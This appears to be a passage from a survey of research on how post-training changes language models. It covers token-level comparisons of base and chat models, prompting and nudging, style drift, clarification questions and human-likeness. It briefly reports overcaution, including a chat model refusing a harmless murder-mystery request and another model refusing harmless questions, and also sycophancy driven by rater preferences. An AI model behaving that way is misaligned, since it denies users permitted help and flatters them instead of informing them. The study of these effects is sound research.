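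The formula also takes the reward as given. It applies whether raters value accuracy, brevity, flattery or lists, and only data about their judgements can show which of these they reward. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour replies that match their own beliefs. If so, sycophancy should be worse where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as when chatbot users rate their own conversations, but no one has tested this yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labels also reflect the rater's state, so people who work under sustained stress might come to prefer more emotionally validating replies. They propose an audit to check for this but have no measurements yet.

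The training objective alone does not predict whether a model will rely more on its prompt or on its parametric memory, because that depends on what raters prefer. If raters prefer answers that follow a supplied document, training will increase the model's reliance on the prompt. If they prefer answers that match what they already believe, training may increase its reliance on parametric memory instead. Only experiments on trained models can show which happened.

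## Base and chat models compared word by word

Researchers can run a base model and the chat model built from it on the same text and compare their predictions at each token. A 2023 comparison found that post-training had changed surprisingly few of these predictions.

### How the base model ranks each word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model reply to 1,000 prompts, always picking its most probable next token. At each position in a reply, they gave the base model the prompt and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

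Of the tokens produced by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, 77.7% were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The researchers put the share of shifted tokens, those outside the top three, at 5 to 7% in three pairs of this size, although the Llama 2 figure works out to 7.8%. Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the three chat models trained with RLHF, as Vicuna and Mistral Instruct had gone through SFT alone.

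The tokens that shifted most often were words that open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello"), organise it ("Here", "To"), or introduce a warning or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Shifted tokens were concentrated near the start of replies. From about the fifth token on, the chat model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five, and towards the end of long replies the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

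One prompt asks who created Superman. Llama 2 Chat thanks the user for asking and then names the two creators. The table covers the first 28 tokens of its reply. Only the last row contains measured values, and the other ranks are illustrative guesses that follow the general pattern.

| Tokens | Rank in the base model | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | Below 3 (shifted) | The base model would more often start with the answer |
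| you, for | 1 | They complete a set phrase |
| asking | 2 or 3 | "your" would fit as well |
| ! | 2 or 3 | A full stop would fit as well |
| The | 2 or 3 | The answer could start directly with "Superman" |
| Super, man, cart, oon, character | 1 | They repeat the question |
| was, created, by | 1 | They turn the question into a statement |
| Jerry | 1 | The base model knows the fact |
| Sie, gel | 1 | They complete the name |
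| and, Joe, Sh, uster | 1 | The base model knows the second name too |
| , | 2 or 3 | The sentence could end here |
| two, American | 1 | They start a common kind of description |
| com, ic, book | 1 | They complete a common phrase |
| artists | 3 (measured) | The base model gives "writers" 58% and "artists" 13% |

The chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. A slightly different model would have written "writers", and the position would have counted as unshifted. The ranking is therefore a coarse measure that can make two similar distributions look different or two different ones look similar.

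Lin and colleagues infer that the facts in a chat model's reply come from pretraining, since words such as the creators' names mostly fall at unshifted positions. The inference is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model is always given the chat model's earlier words. Predicting "gel" after "Jerry Sie" takes little knowledge. If the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and these matches were independent of one another, the base model would reproduce the first ten tokens of a reply only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since early tokens shift more. After the first difference, the base model would be writing a different reply. The method therefore measures how well a base model can continue a chat model's reply, and gives little evidence of how similar the replies would be if each model wrote its own.

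Models that differ far more also agree on most tokens. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, comparing it with 1.5-billion-parameter models from the same family. After the first part of a solution, the large model's top choice differed from that of the small models without reasoning training at roughly 20 to 30% of tokens. Llama 2 and its chat version agreed about as often, although a model twenty times smaller surely knows less. Mathematical solutions may be easier to predict than chat replies, but agreement on three quarters of the tokens cannot by itself show that two models have the same knowledge.

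The two Llama models also received different prompts. Llama 2 Chat's prompt used its own chat template and a system message with instructions to be helpful, respectful and safe, while the base model's prompt used a plain layout with headings for the query and the answer. Some of the warnings and polite openings may come from the system message rather than the training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

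Lin and colleagues designed the ranking test to examine the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-reply pairs, less than a tenth of the number used for InstructGPT's SFT alone. The resulting model won surprisingly often in comparisons with ChatGPT.

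If this hypothesis is right, a good prompt should achieve much of what post-training does. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing a system message and three example conversations. The users in the examples ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the replies in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, often a numbered list, and a closing remark. In the last example, the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone instead.

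The base models then answered 1,000 new instructions. GPT-4 rated 800 replies to ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated 200 replies to harmful requests for safety. The averages over the six scores were as follows.

| Base model | Plain prompt | With URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
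| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With examples in a plain style, the smaller Llama scored only 3.18. Most of the gain therefore came from the styled replies and the system message, though the experiment does not separate their effects. The same model's safety score rose from 1.57 with the plain prompt to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with eight examples.

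These scores are somewhat biased towards URIAL, because OpenAI's models did the rating and the researchers had modelled the examples on those models' style. But a smaller check with human annotators supports the same conclusion. On 100 prompts, they rated Mistral with URIAL and Mistral Instruct as tied in 71% of comparisons, preferred URIAL in 20% and preferred Mistral Instruct in 9%. The result for the large Llama was similar. In OpenAI's earlier test, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons even when prompted. By 2023, base models had improved, and researchers knew which style raters liked.

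Prompting was less successful outside open-ended chat. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested the URIAL prompt on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. With the prompt, the base Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters averaged 47.6%, compared with 56.7% for its chat version. For Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the averages were 59.8% and 74.4%. An early OLMo model refused harmless questions as unsafe, perhaps because it copied the refusal in the prompt too readily.

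### Longer replies and borrowed words

Post-training also changes how much a model puts into one reply. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 434 short questions on disputed subjects, and drew five replies to each. The base model's replies averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412. Most base replies took one side, and the side could change from one reply to the next. The chat model usually presented both sides each time.

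Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different replies express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single reply covers several views. Someone who reads only one reply therefore does not necessarily get less information, even though replies vary less.

They also checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how much of each base reply the chat reply covered and how helpful the base reply was. The base replies with the most uncovered content were mostly unhelpful. This supports the view that post-training filters and combines what the base model would say, at least for questions that invite a survey of views. The chat model's long survey is less useful to someone who wants to know which answer is most common, or who wants a short reply with one opinion.

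Lake and colleagues tested whether the base model could write the long reply itself, using prompts with increasingly specific help. They measured the share of distinct word stems that two replies had in common. With the best prompt, the closest of five base replies had an average overlap of 0.33 with a chat reply on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between two chat replies to the same question. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

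However, the best prompt contained a summary of the chat model's own reply to the question. A base model that can expand such a summary has the necessary language and probably the necessary facts, but it did not have to decide what to include. Choosing the closest of five replies also makes the match look better. The experiment shows that the base model can produce such a reply, but not that it would come up with the content unaided. Lake and colleagues did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters.

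Fei and colleagues used the token differences to improve a base model without training it. In their method, Nudging, a large base model writes the reply until it is uncertain, meaning that its most likely next token has a probability below 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues.

This works because base models are uncertain where chat models differ from them. In a test with the large Llama 2 on school mathematics, the base and chat versions disagreed more than 90% of the time when the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1. In most cases, the small chat model supplied about 10% of the final tokens, mostly formatting and words such as "Great" or "Here".

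| Average over eleven benchmarks | Large base model | Small chat model | The two combined | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 and 7 billion) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27 and 2 billion) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7 and 1 billion) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The combination did about as well as the large chat model, so most of the ability the benchmarks measure must already have been in the large base model. The base models' scores are misleadingly low. For the mathematics problems, Fei and colleagues took the last number in the reply as the answer, so a base model that answers correctly but then continues with a new problem is usually marked wrong. Nudging fixes this partly by using the chat model to determine when the reply ends.

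### Why a few tokens can matter a great deal

One or two tokens can decide which reply a model writes, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a base model begins its reply to some request with "I cannot" once in 1,000 times, and the chat model does so nine times in ten. If the two models agree on everything after those words, they differ on only two tokens of a 200-token refusal, but the chat model is 900 times as likely to write it. A small share of shifted tokens therefore doesn't establish that the effect of post-training is superficial, which is what Lin and colleagues conclude from it.

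An example from Lin and colleagues shows how such an opening can shape the rest of an answer. A user asks for a creative twist for a murder mystery. Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters begins with "I cannot suggest", writes that murder mysteries can upset people, and proposes a scavenger hunt. The base model with the URIAL prompt begins with "Hey there!" and lists ten twists. The researchers do not report the token ranks for this refusal or how often the chat model refuses harmless requests.

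The first words of a reply can also determine whether its answer is right. In one problem from Fei and colleagues, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than her, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The large Llama 2 base model added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. With nudges from the small chat model, the reply opened with "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct answer, 6. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which an opening such as "To find" leads a model into a structured solution. The paper classes this as superficial knowledge, even though these solutions are more often correct.

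Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much a few tokens affect accuracy. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions and inserted the trained model's top token only where the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of all tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain from training.

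The researchers also made the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and then continue on its own. This raised accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. When they kept that opening but used the base model's own top token at later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the choice of token mattered, not just stopping random sampling. Inserting the trained model's tokens nearly doubled the average solution length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, although the base model still wrote 96% of them.

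This result comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and RLHF may work differently. But it shows that changing few tokens does not always mean changing little. The result is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis's other claim, that the base model already had the ability, since the base model generated most of the text.

The threshold of three also misses some important changes. If a user states a false belief and asks whether it is true, a base model may well have both "No" and "Yes" among its top three tokens. If the base model ranks "No" first and the chat model says "Yes", the answer has been reversed, but the method counts the position as marginal at most.

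Comparing models token by token is better at finding differences in form than differences in general behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that such a comparison of two models mainly found details such as single or double dollar signs around formulas, and headings where the other model used bold text. A general tendency, such as agreeing too readily, might change many tokens only slightly. Style words may therefore be prominent in the ranking test partly because it compares single tokens.

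### Limits of the hypothesis

The LIMA result depended on judges who compared whole replies, and such judges can mistake style for ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new problems of the same kind, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, as judge, nevertheless preferred the LIMA model's replies in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics model's in 0.24%. On questions that require several facts in sequence, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%.

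The researchers also varied the number of training examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples in all the model families they tested. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

Their evidence rules out the strong version of the claim, that a few examples are enough for every task. It is less clear whether thousands of worked problems add ability by teaching the model new mathematics or by teaching it to apply reliably what it had already learned. The base models that were better at a task stayed better at every amount of fine-tuning, which fits the second explanation but does not exclude the first.

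*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates the claim in terms of something measurable, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a compressed change to the parameters. If a model has learned a task but does not perform it by default, a short program will be enough.

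For mathematics, translation and instruction following, a few kilobytes could be enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. URIAL's 671 words are about four kilobytes of plain text. In checkpoints from different stages of training, however, reaching the best performance that pretraining made available often took megabytes or even gigabytes before post-training, while less than a kilobyte was enough afterward. On this account, pretraining supplies most of the ability, and post-training makes it much easier to access.

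Reasoning models fit the original hypothesis less well. Li and colleagues found that the disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base falls as the reply gets longer and then stays low. When they compared the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with small models without reasoning training, disagreement fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. Disagreement was highest at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

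The difference in size could explain some disagreement, but a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout, so reasoning training seems to be the main cause. It leads the model to check and redirect its work repeatedly, so an ordinary model still disagrees with it even when given a long stretch of earlier text.

All these tests concern what models write, so they don't show whether base and chat models have the same internal representations. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that the representations differ less for the text a model reads than at the position where it gives its answer.

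### Grammar and vocabulary

Studies of large text collections show differences that a reader would hardly notice in a single reply. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news articles, novels, podcasts and film scripts. They then compared each model's next 500 words with the human author's. The six models were the base and chat versions of two sizes of Llama 3, plus GPT-4o and its smaller version.

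The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and style. The chat models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate (GPT-4o wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring"). They used nominalisations, nouns such as "destruction" that derive from verbs or adjectives, at one and a half to two times the human rate. The Llama base models were closer to the human texts on both features. Model size made little difference, and a program that classified texts by the 66 features often confused the small and large versions of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of the model texts for human ones.

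Vocabulary changed as well. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as the human authors did, and used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. Among the Llama models, the chat versions again differed more from human usage than the base versions did.

The base models had an advantage in this test because pretraining teaches models to continue text. But the chat models were instructed to match the passage's style, tone and diction, and still drifted towards a dense, noun-heavy style. For Llama 3, this is good evidence that post-training narrowed the range of styles the model produced on request, but it does not show whether SFT or preference training was responsible.

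Two studies of newer models find similar habits, but their results are less informative about the cause because they don't come from comparing a chat model with its own base. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) again reports too many participial clauses and nominalisations in nearly every model and type of text, though Qwen models are an exception in creative writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, whereas human revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

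*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares instruction-tuned models from 2025 with older models that had no such training, using *New York Times* articles as a human reference. The newer models wrote longer sentences but used less varied grammar and vocabulary. They were also larger and had different pretraining data, so post-training is only one possible explanation.

### Em dashes and the missing base models

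In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the chat version wrote none. The base figure represents only four dashes in 8,186 words, which could all have come from one essay. The zero is more reliable, because Meta's chat models also produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words of other essays. The chat version also used headings, bullet points and other formatting less often than the base version (5 instances compared with 28), although people often associate such formatting with chat models.

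GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words in three essays requested at 5,000 words. On 1,000-word essays, which are closer to the Llama test, its rate was 10.62. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's higher rate is within the range of the human essays.

Freeburg argues that pretraining on text with Markdown, a simple formatting code common on the web, gives models a weak tendency to use dashes, which RLHF then strengthens or suppresses. The Llama comparison is consistent with suppression. The claim that RLHF strengthened the tendency in GPT-4.1 cannot be tested the same way, because OpenAI has not released the base model. GPT-4.1 might have used many dashes before any post-training, or learned to use them from the example replies in SFT. Comparing its rate with Llama's does not rule out either possibility, since the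 two companies also used different pretraining data.

Even a public base model would answer only part of the question, because isolating the effect of RLHF also requires the checkpoint immediately before it. The rate of em dashes can also change quickly within one company. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, used 1.43 per 1,000 words on the same short essays, about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate.

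## Chat models compared with people

Researchers can measure how far any chat model's behaviour differs from people's, even if its developer never released the base model. To find out whether post-training caused the difference, they also have to test earlier checkpoints of the same model, which again limits them to open-weight families.

### Clarification, acknowledgement and follow-up

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other, using what linguists call grounding acts. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied three of these acts.

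A clarification request checks what the other person meant. In an online English lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" An acknowledgement signals understanding, as when someone says they can't give as much as they would like and a fundraiser replies, "I know what you mean!" A follow-up question asks for more about something the asker has already understood. When a person complains that friends are upset about their leaving for a new job, a supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" "O.K." sounds natural before a follow-up question but odd before a clarification request, which helps to tell them apart.

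The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, on teaching, emotional support and persuasion. For each message from the expert (the teacher, supporter or persuader), the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the expert's next message instead. GPT-4 then labelled each message with at most one act. The table shows the percentage of messages with each act.

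| | Follow-up: people | GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: people | GPT-3.5 | Clarification: people | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

According to the paper, the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. That figure is the mean of the reductions for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarification requests (84.8%). The rates in the table imply smaller average reductions for follow-ups (about 48%) and acknowledgements (about 76%). The gap also varied by setting. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, but less than half as often as the emotional supporters did.

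The gap in acknowledgements depends partly on the counting rule. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it served no other purpose, which excluded messages that said "I understand" and then gave advice, as chat models usually do.

A model can also ask questions in the wrong places. Cohen's kappa measures this. It is 1 if the model and the human expert use an act in exactly the same turns, and 0 if they coincide only as often as expected by chance. GPT-3.5's kappa averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and for acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarification requests. People don't agree very well either. When pairs of counsellors independently continued the same emotional-support conversations, their kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarification requests, though there were only four clarification requests.

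### What preference training changes

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a Mistral base model with 7 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO. They also tested public versions of a Llama model of the same size, trained with SFT and then either DPO or PPO on human comparisons. They conclude that SFT does not improve grounding and that preference training erodes it. Their results for emotional support give the percentage of messages with each act, with agreement on placement in brackets. For people, the bracketed figure is the agreement between counsellors.

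| | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 (0.36) | 12.9 (0.29) | 3.1 (0.48) |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0 (0.18) | 12.1 (0.27) | 0.5 (0.12) |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0 (0.15) | 19.1 (0.19) | 0.9 (0.10) |
| Llama, base | 15.6 (0.18) | 15.3 (0.23) | 3.0 (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2 (0.19) | 16.7 (0.29) | 2.2 (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2 (0.12) | 16.1 (0.18) | 2.1 (0.05) |
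| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1 (0.13) | 14.1 (0.20) | 2.6 (0.07) |

The conclusion holds for follow-up questions, which preference training made 20 to 26% rarer in all three comparisons with an SFT model, but it is too broad for the other grounding acts. DPO raised Mistral's acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1%, well above the human rate, and slightly increased its clarification requests. The share of Mistral's messages with a grounding act therefore rose from about 33% to 36%, while Llama's fell from 34% to 29%.

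Agreement with people on placement fell for all three acts in both models. For Mistral, the confidence intervals before and after DPO overlap for every act, so the two rows alone are weak evidence of a decline. Stronger evidence is that agreement declined over ten checkpoints saved during DPO, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. But this trend comes from a single training run, which the researchers started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement. That checkpoint probably scored high partly by luck, so any further training would probably have lowered its agreement somewhat.

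Much of the gap existed before post-training. The Llama base model asked follow-up questions in 15.6% of its messages, slightly more than half the human rate, and SFT hardly changed that. It requested clarification about as often as people did, but seldom at the same points.

Models ask fewer questions after DPO, and the comparisons used to train them may explain why. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. In most such comparisons, the rater sees only one turn. A question makes that reply less complete, and the rater never sees the better answer it would have made possible. With a small β, even a slight preference against questions can have a large effect on the model.

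Prompting brought the questions back, but the model did not always ask them when people would have. When instructed to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as the human supporters. Its agreement with them on when to follow up rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but its agreement on when to ask for clarification was slightly worse than chance.

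### Grounding in real conversations

In these dialogues the model had to play a human role, but most people don't use chatbots that way. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined logs of real use. Two of its three datasets contain conversations with OpenAI models. One comes from WildChat, which gave people free access in exchange for their data, and the other from Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for 30 conversations.

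| Share of turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases an earlier request | 5% | 4% |

The paper's abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in this comparison were the models' users, who have a different role in the conversation. People who played the assistant clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. The paper also reports that models follow up sixteen times less often than people. This figure again compares models with users, whose follow-ups may be further requests such as "Can you make it longer?" But users followed up 15.6 times as often as the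 models and only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants, so the human assistants also followed up much more than the models.

Chat models differed most clearly from human assistants in how much they wrote and how often users had to correct them. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns. Their users corrected misunderstandings six times as often as people with a human assistant did, for instance by writing that they had meant JavaScript and not Python. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, and 30% if the user's previous turn had already done so. Users also restarted a request from the previous half hour in 10.7% of WildChat sessions. The comparison with human assistants is rough because the tasks differ. A hotel booking, for example, leaves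 less room for misunderstanding than a request for a story.

In the logs, models also acknowledged too much, whereas GPT-3.5 had acknowledged far too little in the simulated dialogues. The two results are compatible because the later study also counted an "I understand" before an answer as an acknowledgment. A model can produce such a phrase without checking what the user meant.

Shaikh and colleagues built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening prompts in WildChat. Some prompts call for a clarification request (one is "I need to remove a heart"), some for a follow-up question, and others for neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right kind of reply for 23% of the prompts on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost always answered directly, so they chose correctly for 96% of the prompts that needed no question but only about 2%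 of the rest.

The low score partly reflects how the researchers built the test. A small model predicted from each prompt how the user would continue, and the researchers kept the prompts for which it was both confident and correct. They did not ask people which prompts required a question. Overall, the small model's predictions were only moderately better than chance. The scores show that chat models very rarely ask questions, but they are a less reliable measure of how often the models should.

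### Newer models

Models from 2026 still rarely ask clarifying questions when a request is vague. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. In one example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". On versions this vague, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

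When the researchers removed only the wording that identified the task and kept all the details, the rates were 1.6, 8.8 and 2.4%. These figures are less worrying because someone who asks for work on an article in five bullet points almost certainly wants a summary, so a person might not ask either.

A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters asked questions in response to 2.0% of the vaguest requests. A system prompt that encouraged questions raised this to 47.2%, but the model then also asked questions in response to 42.8% of the complete requests. Targeted training worked much better. The researchers rewarded questions that drew missing details out of a simulated user, and the trained model asked questions in response to 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. The simulated user always cooperated, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly.

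Zhang and colleagues suspect that post-training suppresses an ability the model already has. Their results fit this, but they tested only post-trained models, so they could not see whether a base model asks more questions. The results do show that further training can change the habit without making the model ask all the time.

How often models ask for clarification also depends on the setting. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models worked through long office tasks and could stop to ask for clarification. GPT-5.2 did so at least once in 52 of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. One of GPT-5.2's questions was whether to use data for the first quarter of the financial year or the calendar year. A wrong guess could spoil hours of work, whereas a chat user can correct a bad answer immediately.

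### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. They assembled Psych-201 with contributions from many research groups. It contains written transcripts from hundreds of experiments on subjects such as risky choices, memory, moral dilemmas and economic games, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

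In one experiment, participants see compound words and press E if the word exists in English and R if it does not. One participant correctly rejects "descentmajor" and "bunkpunk", then also presses R for "seaplane". A model that predicts people well should leave room for such mistakes. The researchers gave each model the instructions and the transcript so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to the participant's actual next response, $a_n$. They then averaged over all N responses:

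$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_n \mid \text{transcript before } a_n)$$

This negative log-likelihood is the pretraining loss computed only on the participants' responses, and a lower value means better predictions. If a model gives the mistaken R for "seaplane" a probability of 0.3, that response adds 1.2 to the sum. If the model puts nearly all the probability on people recognising the word and gives R only 0.01, the response adds 4.6. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, averaged 1.557 per response, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%.

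The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They express each difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. Instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow requests, did worse than their base models by an average of 0.11, and reasoning models by 0.14. Models with added training on images did worse by 0.07. These effects are very small, since psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, but the base model did better in nearly every direct comparison. The main results use plain text without a chat template. The instruction-tuned models did even worse with their own templates.

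The average gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The wider gap means that post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to predict people. Newer chat models do not necessarily predict people worse than older ones did, because the base models improved over the same period. The trend comes from one company's models.

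### Why predictability is not the whole explanation

One possible reason for the gap is that post-training makes models more deterministic. Suppose 70% of people take the safer of two bets. A base model that gives the safe bet a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A chat model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because it gives only 1% to the bet that 30% of people take. Both models would still be right about 70% of people if they had to name a single choice, because both rank the safe bet first.

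If post-training only exaggerated existing preferences in this way, it would raise the loss but leave accuracy unchanged. Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so training must have changed which response they ranked first. Exaggerated preferences may still account for part of the higher loss, and rescaling the chat models' probabilities before scoring them would show how much.

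The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and on language. For reasoning, the researchers suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, since a model that solves every puzzle is a poor guide to how often people fail. For language, they point out that base models are trained on how people use words, which is what these experiments measure. The SFT mask may contribute in both cases, since with it the model is trained to reply to people but not to predict what they will do.

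Telling the model more about the participant did not help it predict individuals. The researchers put short interview answers before the transcript, giving details such as age, gender, nationality and education. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. Such descriptions may still help a model match the average answers of a group, as earlier studies found.

### Training a model to resemble people

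Most post-training rewards correct or helpful answers, but fine-tuning with a different target can make models more like people. Binz and colleagues tested this with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of their dataset. Centaur predicted people better on experiments that were not part of its training, with an average improvement of 0.28, about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training. These experiments used the same transcript format and often the same general kinds of task, so the result shows that Centaur can generalise within psychology experiments, but not that it behaves like a person elsewhere.

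Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, tried the same with conversation, training models to exchange private messages in Chinese the way friends or relatives might. The model receives a description of a character, a relationship and a situation, then decides what to write, how long to wait before sending it, and when to stop. The SFT data contained 16,436 such decisions. For the reinforcement learning that followed, a language model scored whole conversations on ten qualities, including natural wording, consistency with the character and sensitivity to emotion.

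A conversation passes the strict test only if it meets every criterion, both in each turn and as a whole. The original 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model passed 16% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 19% and reinforcement learning to 39%. Without special training, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 32% of the time, GPT-5.5 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 10%.

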